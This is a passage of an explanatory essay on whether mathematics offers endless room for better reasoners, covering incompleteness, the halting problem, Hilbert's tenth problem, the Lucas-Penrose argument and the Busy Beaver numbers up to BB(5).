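# Mathematics as an inexhaustible domain with fixed rules

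## What does it mean to call mathematics an inexhaustible domain with fixed rules?

Mathematics is the study of numbers, shapes, sets and other abstract structures through proof. A proof starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and reaches a theorem by steps that other people can check. Mathematics differs from most fields in that its rules are explicit enough for a computer program to apply, and there are always more theorems to prove.

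Together, fixed rules and an endless supply of theorems suggest that a more capable reasoner, human or artificial, will always have more to do in mathematics, however good the best existing reasoner is. Whether this is true depends on what "inexhaustible" means, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

The word "inexhaustible", in this use, comes from logic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems, which imply that no consistent list of axioms of the usual kind answers every question about the whole numbers. He returned to the philosophical side of the matter in a 1951 lecture at Brown University (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*), where he spoke of the "incompletability of mathematics". Franzén (2017), in *Introduction*, quotes this passage as the positive side of a result better known for its negative one. *Introduction*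 opens Franzén's book *Inexhaustibility* (2003), which starts from the idea that anyone who recognises a set of axioms as correct can extend it. The French philosopher Jean Cavaillès (1903–1944) reached a similar idea independently of Gödel, according to Nakamura's Japanese essay comparing the two men, *〈数学の無尽蔵性〉と二つの哲学*.

Some mathematicians now imagine the opposite, a distant time when a superintelligent AI has every proof they could ever invent (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). People take this idea seriously because recent progress has been so fast. Mint reports that an OpenAI model from about 2021 scored 55% on a test of school sums, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, and that five years later an internal OpenAI model had solved several hundred open problems. The article attributes part of this speed to the fact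 that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, which lets a model learn from its mistakes.

### Axioms, rules and proofs

A very small proof shows what "fixed rules" means. In its notation, 0 is zero and a stroke means "the next number", so 0′ is one and 0″ is two. Two axioms about addition hold for all whole numbers x and y: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. There is one rule of inference, or permitted kind of step: if two expressions are equal, either may replace the other. The proof then takes three lines.

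1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, by the second axiom, with 0′ for x and 0 for y.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, by the first axiom, with 0′ for x.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, by the rule, which puts 0′ in place of 0′ + 0 in line 1.

The last line is the theorem 1 + 1 = 2. Checking the proof takes no insight, since each line is either an axiom with particular numbers filled in or follows from earlier lines by the rule.

A formal system is a list of axioms together with mechanical rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds a condition that does much of the work: a program must be able to recognise whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. It follows that a program can also recognise whether a given text is a proof. This is the sense in which the rules are fixed. A text that is a proof in some formal system today will still be one in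 a thousand years, whoever wrote it. (Whether mathematicians must stay with one list of axioms is another matter.)

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for whether a text is a proof with a test for whether a statement is a theorem. A system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has the first test but usually lacks the second. So a reasoner, like a beginner at chess, may know the rules perfectly and still have no idea what to do next.

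Two formal systems matter most. The first, Peano arithmetic (PA), deals with the whole numbers. It contains the two axioms above, a few others about succession and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that the language of PA can express, but a program can recognise every one of them. Juliette Kennedy, a logician interviewed in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026), calls these axioms "blindingly obvious".

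Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC, is much stronger. Its axioms are only about sets, and mathematicians build numbers, functions and spaces from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is worthless, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A statement is independent of a system if the system can neither prove nor refute it. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, which asserts that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Paul Cohen completed the proof of its independence from ZFC in 1963. Independence is always relative to a particular system, and Wolchover notes that logicians can add axioms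 that make the continuum hypothesis true, or others that make it false.

### What a program can decide, and what Lean checks

To ask what reasoners in general can do, one needs a definition of mechanical procedure that does not depend on any particular computer. Alan Turing gave one in a 1936–7 paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square, and the symbol there and the current state together determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. There is no limit on how long the machine may run. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* states as the claim that for any computable problem, some Turing machine computes the answer.

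A computable reasoner is any reasoner, human or machine, whose output a computer program could in principle produce. AI systems that run on ordinary computers qualify. Philosophers have long disputed whether human mathematicians do. The definition ignores limits on memory, though some computable functions may need more than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

There are tasks that no program can do, even on these generous terms. The best known is the halting problem, which Wikipedia's *Halting problem* describes as deciding, from a description of a program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Turing's 1936 work established that no single program can do this correctly for all programs. He wrote about close relatives of the problem, such as whether a machine will ever print a certain symbol, and the present name came later. A program can still answer correctly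 in a great many cases.

Much of number theory can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. For example, a program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that there is no such number, is false, so determining whether it halts would settle the conjecture. The same method works for any conjecture that a single counterexample would refute.

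Proofs written out in full are so long that checking them mechanically was for a long time only a theoretical possibility. Proof assistants have made it practical. Lean, the one most used in recent AI work, is a language in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Translating an ordinary statement and its proof into such a language is called formalisation. Lean is based on a form of type theory instead of ZFC, and a normal Lean proof relies on at most three standard axioms. A built-in command lists the axioms a proof relies on, which also reveals gaps. If a user writes "sorry" in place of a proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* does for the theorem 2 = 2, the command lists the omission as an extra axiom.

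Lean's reference manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. The kernel checks only the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives examples of how this can mislead people. A user can define a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it. A user can also redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean also cannot determine whether an axiom that a user has added is consistent with the others.

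The manual puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as deliberately deceptive code. For these proofs, it recommends that the statement come from a trusted source and that independent checkers examine the proof. Someone must still read the statement and judge whether it means what it should. The fixed rules determine whether a proof correctly derives a theorem from the axioms, but not which theorem to prove or whether it is worth proving.

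### Perfect play, and theorems by the million

Fixed rules alone do not guarantee a reasoner room to improve. Noughts and crosses has fixed rules but only 765 different positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same. A player who follows a short list of priorities (complete a line of three, block the opponent's line, create a double threat, and so on) never loses, and two such players always draw. Against a perfect opponent, a far more capable mind would do no better than a bright ten-year-old.

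Chess is also finite under its tournament rules, so there is a limit to how well it can be played, though the game is far too large for anyone to have worked out perfect play. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, predicted that the ratings of chess programs would soon level off because "you can’t get better than perfect". The limit exists even if the prediction was wrong about the timing.

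Unlike both games, arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, but this alone does not show that it has no ceiling. The list "1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4" never ends, yet a pocket calculator with a long enough display can compute every entry, and someone who understands addition gains nothing from the millionth. One can also generate infinitely many theorems from a single theorem A by writing "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on.

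In 2019 Google DeepMind released a set of well over 100 million mathematical questions and answers. Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes them as within reach of a bright schoolchild. One asks for the sum of a negative decimal and a whole number, another for the chance of drawing three letters in a given order. A program generated the questions by set procedures, and could have kept generating them indefinitely without requiring any new skill to solve them.

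Some theories that go beyond sums to more general statements also have infinitely many theorems that a single fixed method can decide. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that one program can decide every statement in the part of arithmetic that has addition but not multiplication. This part includes general statements, such as that every whole number is either double some number or one more than double some number, and it has infinitely many theorems that look nothing like one another. Alfred Tarski later found such a program for the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, and showed that elementary Euclidean geometry is decidable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these as theories to which Gödel's theorems do not apply.

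Unlike noughts and crosses, these theories still leave some room for improvement. A method that always works may take an absurdly long time, so a reasoner with a quicker one would be better in practice. The same is true of chess. But this room for improvement comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than their number.

### Three things that "inexhaustible" can mean

The discussion so far has used the word loosely. It covers three separate claims, and it will help to give each a name.

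- Endless theorems: the supply of theorems never runs out.
- No finisher: no single reasoner can settle every question.
- Permanent headroom: at every level of ability there are questions that reward more ability.

Headroom here means how much better a more capable reasoner could do than the best existing one. Almost any formal system has endless theorems, even addition-only arithmetic, where one program can decide every statement. Having endless theorems therefore does not by itself imply either of the other two properties.

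The claim that no reasoner could finish mathematics is much stronger. For computable reasoners that make no mistakes, it follows from the halting problem, because if such a reasoner could tell whether every program halts, a program that reproduced its answers would solve a problem that no program can solve. But this doesn't show that a better reasoner would get further, since every reasoner may fail on the same questions. Similarly, no forecaster can predict every toss of a fair coin, and being cleverer doesn't help. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* distinguishes two reasons why a task may leave little headroom above human level. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that even a superintelligence could not do them well. Mathematical questions that no possible reasoner could answer would belong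 to the second group, so they would make mathematics impossible to finish without giving a better mathematician anything more to do.

Only permanent headroom supports the original claim that a more capable reasoner will always have more to do, but two trivial cases also fit the wording. First, suppose a reasoner cannot tell whether a certain program halts, and the program never does. Storing the answer "it does not halt" in the reasoner's memory lets it give one more correct answer without improving its thinking. Second, a faster computer can always multiply longer numbers in an hour, but few people would count that as room for greater intelligence. The interesting version of the claim requires questions for which better reasoning, such as a new idea, a shorter route or a well-chosen definition, helps more than a stored answer or a larger machine would. One may also want the questions to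 be worth asking.

Any argument from the nature of mathematics to the prospects of a better reasoner must therefore establish permanent headroom in this stricter sense. A proof that every reasoner must fail somewhere is only part of such an argument, which must also give a reason to think that a better reasoner would succeed where a worse one fails.

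## Do the incompleteness theorems show that no reasoner can finish mathematics?

People usually cite Gödel's two incompleteness theorems as evidence that nobody can finish mathematics. The theorems are about formal systems, so applying them to reasoners takes a further argument.

Gödel announced his first theorem in a casual remark at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. The mathematician John von Neumann, who was in the audience, wrote to him that November about a striking corollary. Gödel had already found it himself and sent it off for publication, and it is now the second theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two in roughly this form, which includes an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936:

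- First theorem: any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements it can neither prove nor refute.
- Second theorem: no such system can prove its own consistency.

Every condition is necessary. An inconsistent system proves everything, so it is complete but useless. Taking all the true statements about whole numbers as axioms gives a consistent and complete list, but no program can recognise the axioms on it, so it does not count as a formal system. The "certain amount" of arithmetic required is very small. Robinson arithmetic is enough for the first theorem, and it has only seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, with no principle of induction. The standard proofs of the second theorem need a little more, including a weak form of induction. PA and ZFC have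 far more than either theorem requires.

### From the halting problem to incompleteness

Gödel's original proof gives every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. A proof of the same result using the halting problem is shorter and makes it easier to see what the theorems imply for a reasoner.

The first step is to prove that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose some program H did. Given the text of any program P and any input for it, H would always correctly output "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P as input and works as follows.

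1. D uses H to find out whether P halts when P's input is its own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts.

Consider what happens when D is given its own text as input. If D halts, then H must have output "runs forever", which was wrong. If D runs forever, then H must have output "halts", which was also wrong. So H cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how H works or how large it is, so it also applies to an AI system far more capable than any that exists.

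Next, take a formal system F whose language can express statements such as "program P halts on input x". Suppose that F is both sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and complete. Then a program could decide whether P halts on x by going through all possible texts, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a proof in F that P halts on x or that it runs forever. Because F is complete, the program would eventually find one of these proofs, and because F is sound, the proof's conclusion would be true. But no program can decide halting for every P and x, so F cannot be both sound and complete.

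If P halts, one can prove it by writing out the run from start to finish, and a system with a little arithmetic can reproduce that calculation line by line. So F proves every true statement that a particular program halts, and the truths about halting that it misses all have the form "P runs forever".

So far this shows only that F misses something. A small change to D produces a specific example. Let S be a program that reads the text of a program P and searches the proofs in F, halting if it finds a proof that P runs forever on its own text. Suppose F proved that S runs forever on its own text. Then S, given that text, would find the proof and halt. F would also prove that S halts, since it can verify each step of the run, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore contains no such proof, and S does run forever. "S runs forever on its own text" is then a true statement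 that F cannot prove. It plays the same role as Gödel's sentence, and both can be constructed mechanically from a description of F.

F might still prove the false statement that S halts, because consistency is weaker than soundness. For example, if PA is consistent, then so is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Gödel ruled out such cases by assuming something stronger than consistency. Rosser later needed only consistency, because he used a slightly different sentence.

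The second theorem follows from the same example. The argument about S is elementary enough to formalize in F, if F includes slightly more arithmetic, so F proves "if F is consistent, then S runs forever on its own text". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove that S runs forever, and no consistent F can do that. The full proof is laborious, and the first detailed version, for PA, did not appear until 1939.

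The incompleteness theorems are only about what follows in one particular system, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding to read them as showing that there are truths nobody can prove. Anyone can add "S runs forever on its own text" to F as a new axiom, and the enlarged system proves it in one line. But the enlarged system is also a formal system, so it has a gap of its own. Adding the missing axiom would repair a list from which someone had left one out by mistake, but adding an axiom to PA in this way still leaves it incomplete.

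### Equations that no method can settle

Equations may seem closer to ordinary mathematics than a program that searches for proofs about itself. A Diophantine equation is built from unknowns and integers by addition and multiplication, and its solutions must be integers (whole numbers, including negative ones). The equation x² + y² = 2 has exactly four solutions, since x and y can each be 1 or −1, while x² + y² = 3 has none.

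In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert published a list of open problems. In the tenth, which *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026) quotes in full, he asked for a process that determines in finitely many steps whether a Diophantine equation with any number of unknowns has a solution. Such a process is easy to find for equations with one unknown, because any non-zero solution must divide the last non-zero coefficient, which leaves only a few candidates to try.

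There is none. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved in 1961 that no program can do this if the equations may also have unknowns as exponents. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich supplied the missing piece for ordinary Diophantine equations. What the four proved together is that polynomials can imitate programs. Take any set of whole numbers that a program can list. Then there is a polynomial p with integer coefficients such that a number n belongs to the set exactly when

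p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has a solution in whole numbers x₁ to xₖ.

To apply this to halting, we can number all the programs that need no input. A program can list the numbers of those that halt by running them all in turn, a few steps at a time, and printing the number of each one that stops. So there is a polynomial p for this set, and program number n halts exactly when the corresponding equation has a solution. A process of the kind Hilbert wanted would therefore decide halting, which no program can do.

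The first incompleteness theorem has a version for Diophantine equations too. If ZFC does not prove false statements of the form "this program halts", then there is a Diophantine equation that has no solutions, but ZFC cannot prove that it has none. The equation would be long and ugly, but anyone who can multiply could understand the question and, given enough paper, check a proposed solution.

Later work has shown how widespread the difficulty is. Zhi-Wei Sun proved that no program can decide which equations in eleven integer unknowns have solutions, and *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (Sun, 2026) lowers the number to ten. *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (2024) extends the negative answer to every infinite ring generated from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Fractions do not form such a ring, and it was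 a well-known open question whether a program could decide which equations have solutions in fractions. In a November preprint, *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields*, Sun (2026) credits OpenAI with proving earlier that year that no program can, and builds on that proof.

### Parts of mathematics that a program can finish

If the unknowns may be any real numbers, the same equations become manageable. Tarski's method for the elementary theory of the real numbers removes the phrase "there is a number" from a statement, one occurrence at a time. For example, "there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² is at least 4c, a condition that doesn't mention x. Tarski showed that one can always find such a replacement, however complicated the statement, until all that remains is a comparison between particular numbers, which a program can check.

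The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers, even though they include them, because the elementary language of the real numbers cannot single out the whole numbers. In that language one can ask whether x² + y² = 3 has a solution, but not whether it has one in which x and y are whole. Polynomials in whole numbers can imitate the separate steps of a program, and Tarski's theory cannot express this.

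Presburger's arithmetic covers the whole numbers but leaves out multiplication. Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that keeping multiplication and leaving out addition also gives a complete theory. So incompleteness in the whole numbers requires both operations. Any complete formal system is decidable, because a program can list its theorems until either the statement in question or its negation appears.

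So whether anyone can finish mathematics depends on which part of it you mean. A program can answer every question in the elementary language of Euclidean geometry, a subject people studied for two thousand years, but no program can answer every question about whole-number equations.

### What this means for a computable reasoner

The argument about the search program S carries over to reasoners almost unchanged. Let R be a computable reasoner that asserts one statement after another and never asserts a false one. R may work from axioms, from experience or from some method that nobody understands. Since a program can reproduce everything R asserts, there is a version of S, call it T, that searches through R's assertions instead of through proofs. Given the text of a program P, T searches until it finds R's assertion that P runs forever on its own text, and then halts. If R ever asserted that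 T runs forever on its own text, T would find that assertion when given its own text and halt, so the assertion would be false. Since R asserts nothing false, it never asserts this statement. T therefore never halts on its own text, which makes the statement true.

Therefore, no error-free computable reasoner can settle every question, and none of them is the best. Adding the true statement that R misses to what R asserts gives a better reasoner. The new reasoner is also computable and error-free, so it too misses a truth, which a third reasoner can assert, and so on forever.

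This leaves permanent room for improvement, but only in a trivial sense, since the better reasoner differs from R by one stored sentence. For every yes-or-no question, some program gives the right answer, because one program always outputs "yes" and another always outputs "no". The argument shows only that no single program is right about everything.

The assumption that R makes no errors also matters more than it may seem. Consider a reasoner that runs every program and guesses "runs forever" until the program stops, then changes its answer to "halts". Its final answer is correct for every program. The trouble is that nobody can tell, while a program is still running, whether the current answer is the final one. A reasoner that may revise its answers can thus be right about every halting question in the long run without ever being in a position to announce that it has finished. (Some harder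 questions about whole numbers defeat even this kind of reasoner.)

For existing AI systems, other limits matter before incompleteness does. Any real machine makes only finitely many assertions before someone switches it off, while the theorem is about what it could not settle even if it ran forever with unlimited memory. The Busy Beaver numbers give some evidence on a separate question, which is how simple the first questions it could not settle can be.

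### Are human mathematicians an exception?

All of this concerns computable reasoners, and human mathematicians may not be computable. Gödel considered this possibility in his 1951 lecture and concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the mind could conceive would settle them. He added that both might be true.

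Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the argument with three collections of statements: T contains the true ones, K those that an idealised human mind could prove, and F those that a given machine could produce. Everything in K is true, because a proof of a falsehood does not count as a proof. If the mind is equivalent to some machine, then K and F are the same, so everything in F is true as well. The incompleteness theorem then supplies a true statement that is missing from F. The statement's negation is false, so it is missing too. Since F is the same as K, the idealised mind would be able neither to prove nor to refute the statement.

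The idealisation matters here because Koellner allows this mind, for the sake of argument, to know every truth of pure logic, and most of those have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. No actual mathematician is like this, and mortality alone ensures that they will all leave problems unsolved.

Gödel called the disjunction (the "either … or" statement) a mathematically established fact. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) reports a consensus that his argument for it is definitive, but no consensus that there is compelling evidence for or against either half. Avron (2020) questions the basis for this claim and lists half a dozen works that severely criticise the disjunction. One is by Koellner, who shows that the disjunction is provable once natural assumptions about truth and idealised proof are made explicit, but is sceptical of the terms of the whole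 debate.

Gödel believed on philosophical grounds that the mind surpasses every machine. He thought human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. He did not claim that his theorems proved the mind's superiority. Rachael Alvir, one of the logicians Wolchover interviewed, makes a similar point about the other half of the disjunction, that absolutely unsolvable problems exist. She thinks the mathematical results cannot settle this by themselves, and that the independence of the continuum hypothesis from ZFC is very little evidence for it.

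Others have claimed more than Gödel did. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued that the theorems prove that minds are not machines. He reasoned that a machine is a formal system in physical form. If it is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true but that we can see is true. He concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in books of 1989 and 1994, and also claimed that consciousness must arise from quantum processes (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

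If Lucas and Penrose were right, the best possible human mathematician would always be better than the best possible AI system on an ordinary computer. Most philosophers and logicians think they are wrong. Putnam gave the standard reply in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's theorem establishes only that the missing formula is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional as well as we can. To do better than the machine, we would have to know that the system is consistent.

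Koellner gives an example of how hard it can be to see whether a system is consistent. The system is PA with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. Logicians know how to state the hypothesis so that, if it is false, a finite calculation refutes it. PA can carry out that calculation, so the new system would then contradict itself. If the hypothesis is true, the new system has only true axioms and is consistent. Determining whether it is consistent is therefore exactly as hard as settling the Riemann hypothesis. A mind that could do this for every system would have an unfailing method for all questions of this kind, including whether a given program runs forever. No machine has such a method, so anyone who assumes that people have one is assuming what Lucas set out to prove.

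People do misjudge whether a formal system is consistent. In 1932 Alonzo Church, one of the best logicians of the century, suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system that Church had devised. He could not see by inspection that the system was inconsistent, but Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that it was.

The reply applies equally to our own reasoning. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), a core objection to Lucas and Penrose is that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. If a machine F does capture everything we can prove, then we cannot prove its missing formula either, because we cannot prove that F is consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of Penrose's second book, the philosopher David Chalmers says the natural position for an advocate of AI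 is that a sound formal system captures our powers but cannot demonstrate its own soundness. Davis, who worked on the tenth problem, also thought that human brains cannot get past incompleteness. *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of his work, mentions two short papers in which he argued against Penrose.

Lucas's move doesn't require a human, either. A program that assumes "F is consistent" can derive the formula F can't prove as easily as a person who believes the same thing. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes machine-checked versions of both theorems in Lean.

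The preprint *Provability of Consistency* (2026) contends that the sentence used in the second theorem demands more than consistency requires, and that PA can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to Hilbert's, by showing that its actual derivations contain no contradiction. On this view, PA does not have the limitation that Lucas's argument relied on. This reading of "consistent" is contested, and it does not change the second theorem. It has long been known that the wording matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a system can prove its own "consistency" if the claim is worded in a certain artificial way, so the theorem applies only to sentences that express consistency in a suitably natural form.

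Penrose's 1994 book gives a new argument meant to avoid the standard objections. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that the argument seems to rely on an unrestricted notion of truth, one that applies even to statements about truth itself. Such a notion leads to paradoxes like "this sentence is false", and Shapiro concludes that if Penrose does rely on it, his premises contradict one another.

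Koellner describes results that bear on whether a better argument from the incompleteness theorems could succeed where Lucas's failed. They start from a list of assumptions about truth and about what an idealised mind can prove, which is meant to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose took for granted. William Reinhardt showed that one can add "the mind is equivalent to some machine" to these assumptions without contradiction, so nobody can disprove that claim from them. Timothy Carlson later showed that one can even add that the mind knows it is equivalent to some machine. But Reinhardt also proved that adding that there is a particular machine which the mind knows to be its equal does produce a contradiction, so under these assumptions the mind cannot know which machine it is.

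Gödel had anticipated this in 1951. He said that if the mind is a machine, it cannot completely understand how it works, and it would mistake this inability for its own inexhaustibility.

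## What do the Busy Beaver numbers show about how far a reasoner can get?

Every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves open whether a particular program halts, but the incompleteness theorems give little idea of how small that program can be. If the smallest one had a million lines, most mathematicians could ignore it. In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game, which makes the size measurable. Players take all the programs of a given size and look for the one that runs longest before it stops.

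### Six steps on a blank tape

The programs are Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1. A table with 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol, describes a machine completely. Each entry either stops the machine or gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a state to enter next. Every machine starts on a tape of zeros and either halts or runs forever. The nth Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts.

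There are 4n + 1 possible entries and therefore (4n + 1)²ⁿ possible tables, which makes 6,561 for two states. Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, a survey from 2020, gives this two-state champion:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

It starts in state A and visits only four squares of the tape. The last column gives their contents after each step.

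| Step | State | Reads | Action | The four squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | writes 1, moves left | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | halts | 1 1 1 1 |

The halting step counts, so BB(2) is at least 6. To show that it is exactly 6, one must also prove that every other two-state machine either halts within six steps or never halts. Nick Drozd, who blogs about these machines, writes in *The Lin-Rado Busy Beaver Proof* (2020) that the same is true of larger ones: a long-running machine gives a lower bound, and the tricky part is showing that anything that runs longer will never halt.

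### No program can keep up

BB(n) eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute. For any such function f, there is a machine that writes the number n on its blank tape, computes f(n), and then idles for f(n) more steps before halting. Computing f and idling take a fixed number of states, whatever n is. Writing n takes only a few states for each binary digit, and a million has only 20 binary digits. The machine's total number of states therefore grows far more slowly than n and is eventually smaller than n. Adding unused states then brings the total to exactly n. This n-state machine halts after more than f(n) steps, so BB(n) is greater than f(n).

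A computable reasoner therefore can't even give correct upper limits on BB(n) for every n. If it names a limit for each n, BB(n) exceeds that limit for every n past some point. Correct limits would also let one solve the halting problem, since one could run each n-state machine for that many steps and know that any machine still running would never stop.

The early values already involve famous problems. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a Lean proof verifies its construction. Determining BB(25) would therefore require settling the conjecture, among many other things. A similar machine for the Riemann hypothesis has 744 states, and 15 states are enough for a hard number-theory conjecture by Paul Erdős.

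### Settling BB(5)

Mathematicians know five values: BB(1) = 1, BB(2) = 6, BB(3) = 21, BB(4) = 107 and BB(5) = 47,176,870. Experts have twice been too pessimistic about proving the next one. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes both men and presents a proof of that value.

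Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the five-state champion by computer search in 1989. According to Aaronson's survey, the machine in effect stores a number x on its tape and keeps replacing it. If x is a multiple of 3, it becomes (5x + 18)/3, and if x leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, it becomes (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, the machine halts. Starting from 0, x becomes 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on until it reaches 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. The machine spends most of its 47 million steps moving back and forth along the tape to carry out this arithmetic.

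Researchers still had to show that no other five-state machine halts later. In 2022 Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student according to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*, set up the Busy Beaver Challenge, a website where anyone could help. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and some remain anonymous.

There are about 16.7 trillion tables with five states, but many of them differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never reaches. The team therefore used a program that builds up the tables gradually. It starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, then makes one copy for each way of filling in that entry and repeats the process with every copy. This leaves only 181,385,789 machines to examine.

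The team runs each of these through a series of programs it calls deciders, which output "halts", "runs forever" or "unknown". Because of the halting theorem, no decider can settle every machine, so the skill lies in inventing deciders that settle large families of them.

| Method | Machines decided |
|---|---|
| Limited run, with a check for loops | 175,373,810 |
| First closed-set method | 6,005,142 |
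| Three further closed-set methods | 6,617 |
| Run of up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already decided | 24 |
| Individual proof | 13 |

A closed-set method looks for a set of configurations, each made up of the machine's state, its position and the contents of the tape. The set must contain the starting configuration and no halting one, and one step from any configuration in the set must lead to a configuration in the set. The machine can then never leave the set, so it never halts. In the same way, a chess player can tell, without following any moves, that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one.

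A limited run and a check for loops were enough to settle almost 97% of the machines, but the last few took years. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, listed 43 difficult machines, and two of them were still the hardest near the end. Skelet #1 falls into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Skelet #17 fitted none of the known families, and *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is devoted to proving that the machine never halts. The formal version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

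In spring 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean and since renamed Rocq. The proof carries out the enumeration, runs the deciders and includes the 13 individual arguments. A computer with 13 processor cores can check it in about 45 minutes. A sceptic who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file with the main statement and its definitions. The Busy Beaver Challenge's announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, reports that independent Coq experts confirmed that the formal statement means what it should. According to Blanchard and colleagues, nobody used AI code completion to write the proof.

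BB(5) is a good example of headroom in the strict sense, where better reasoning helps more than a larger computer. A computer simulating the Turing machine Skelet #1 at a billion billion steps a second would not reach the machine's loop within the age of the universe. People found the loop by working out a shorter description of what Skelet #1 does.

### Six states and Antihydra

After the same trimming there are about 33 billion machines with six states, and one of them runs for so long that its running time needs a special notation, which is due to Donald Knuth. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 2↑4 is 2⁴, or 16. Two arrows give a tower of powers: 2↑↑4 is 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, with four 2s in all, which comes to 65,536. Three arrows repeat the tower operation, so

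2↑↑↑5 = 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑2))).

The innermost bracket is 4, and the next is 2↑↑4, or 65,536. The third is a tower of 65,536 twos, a number far larger than any quantity in physics, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is that number.

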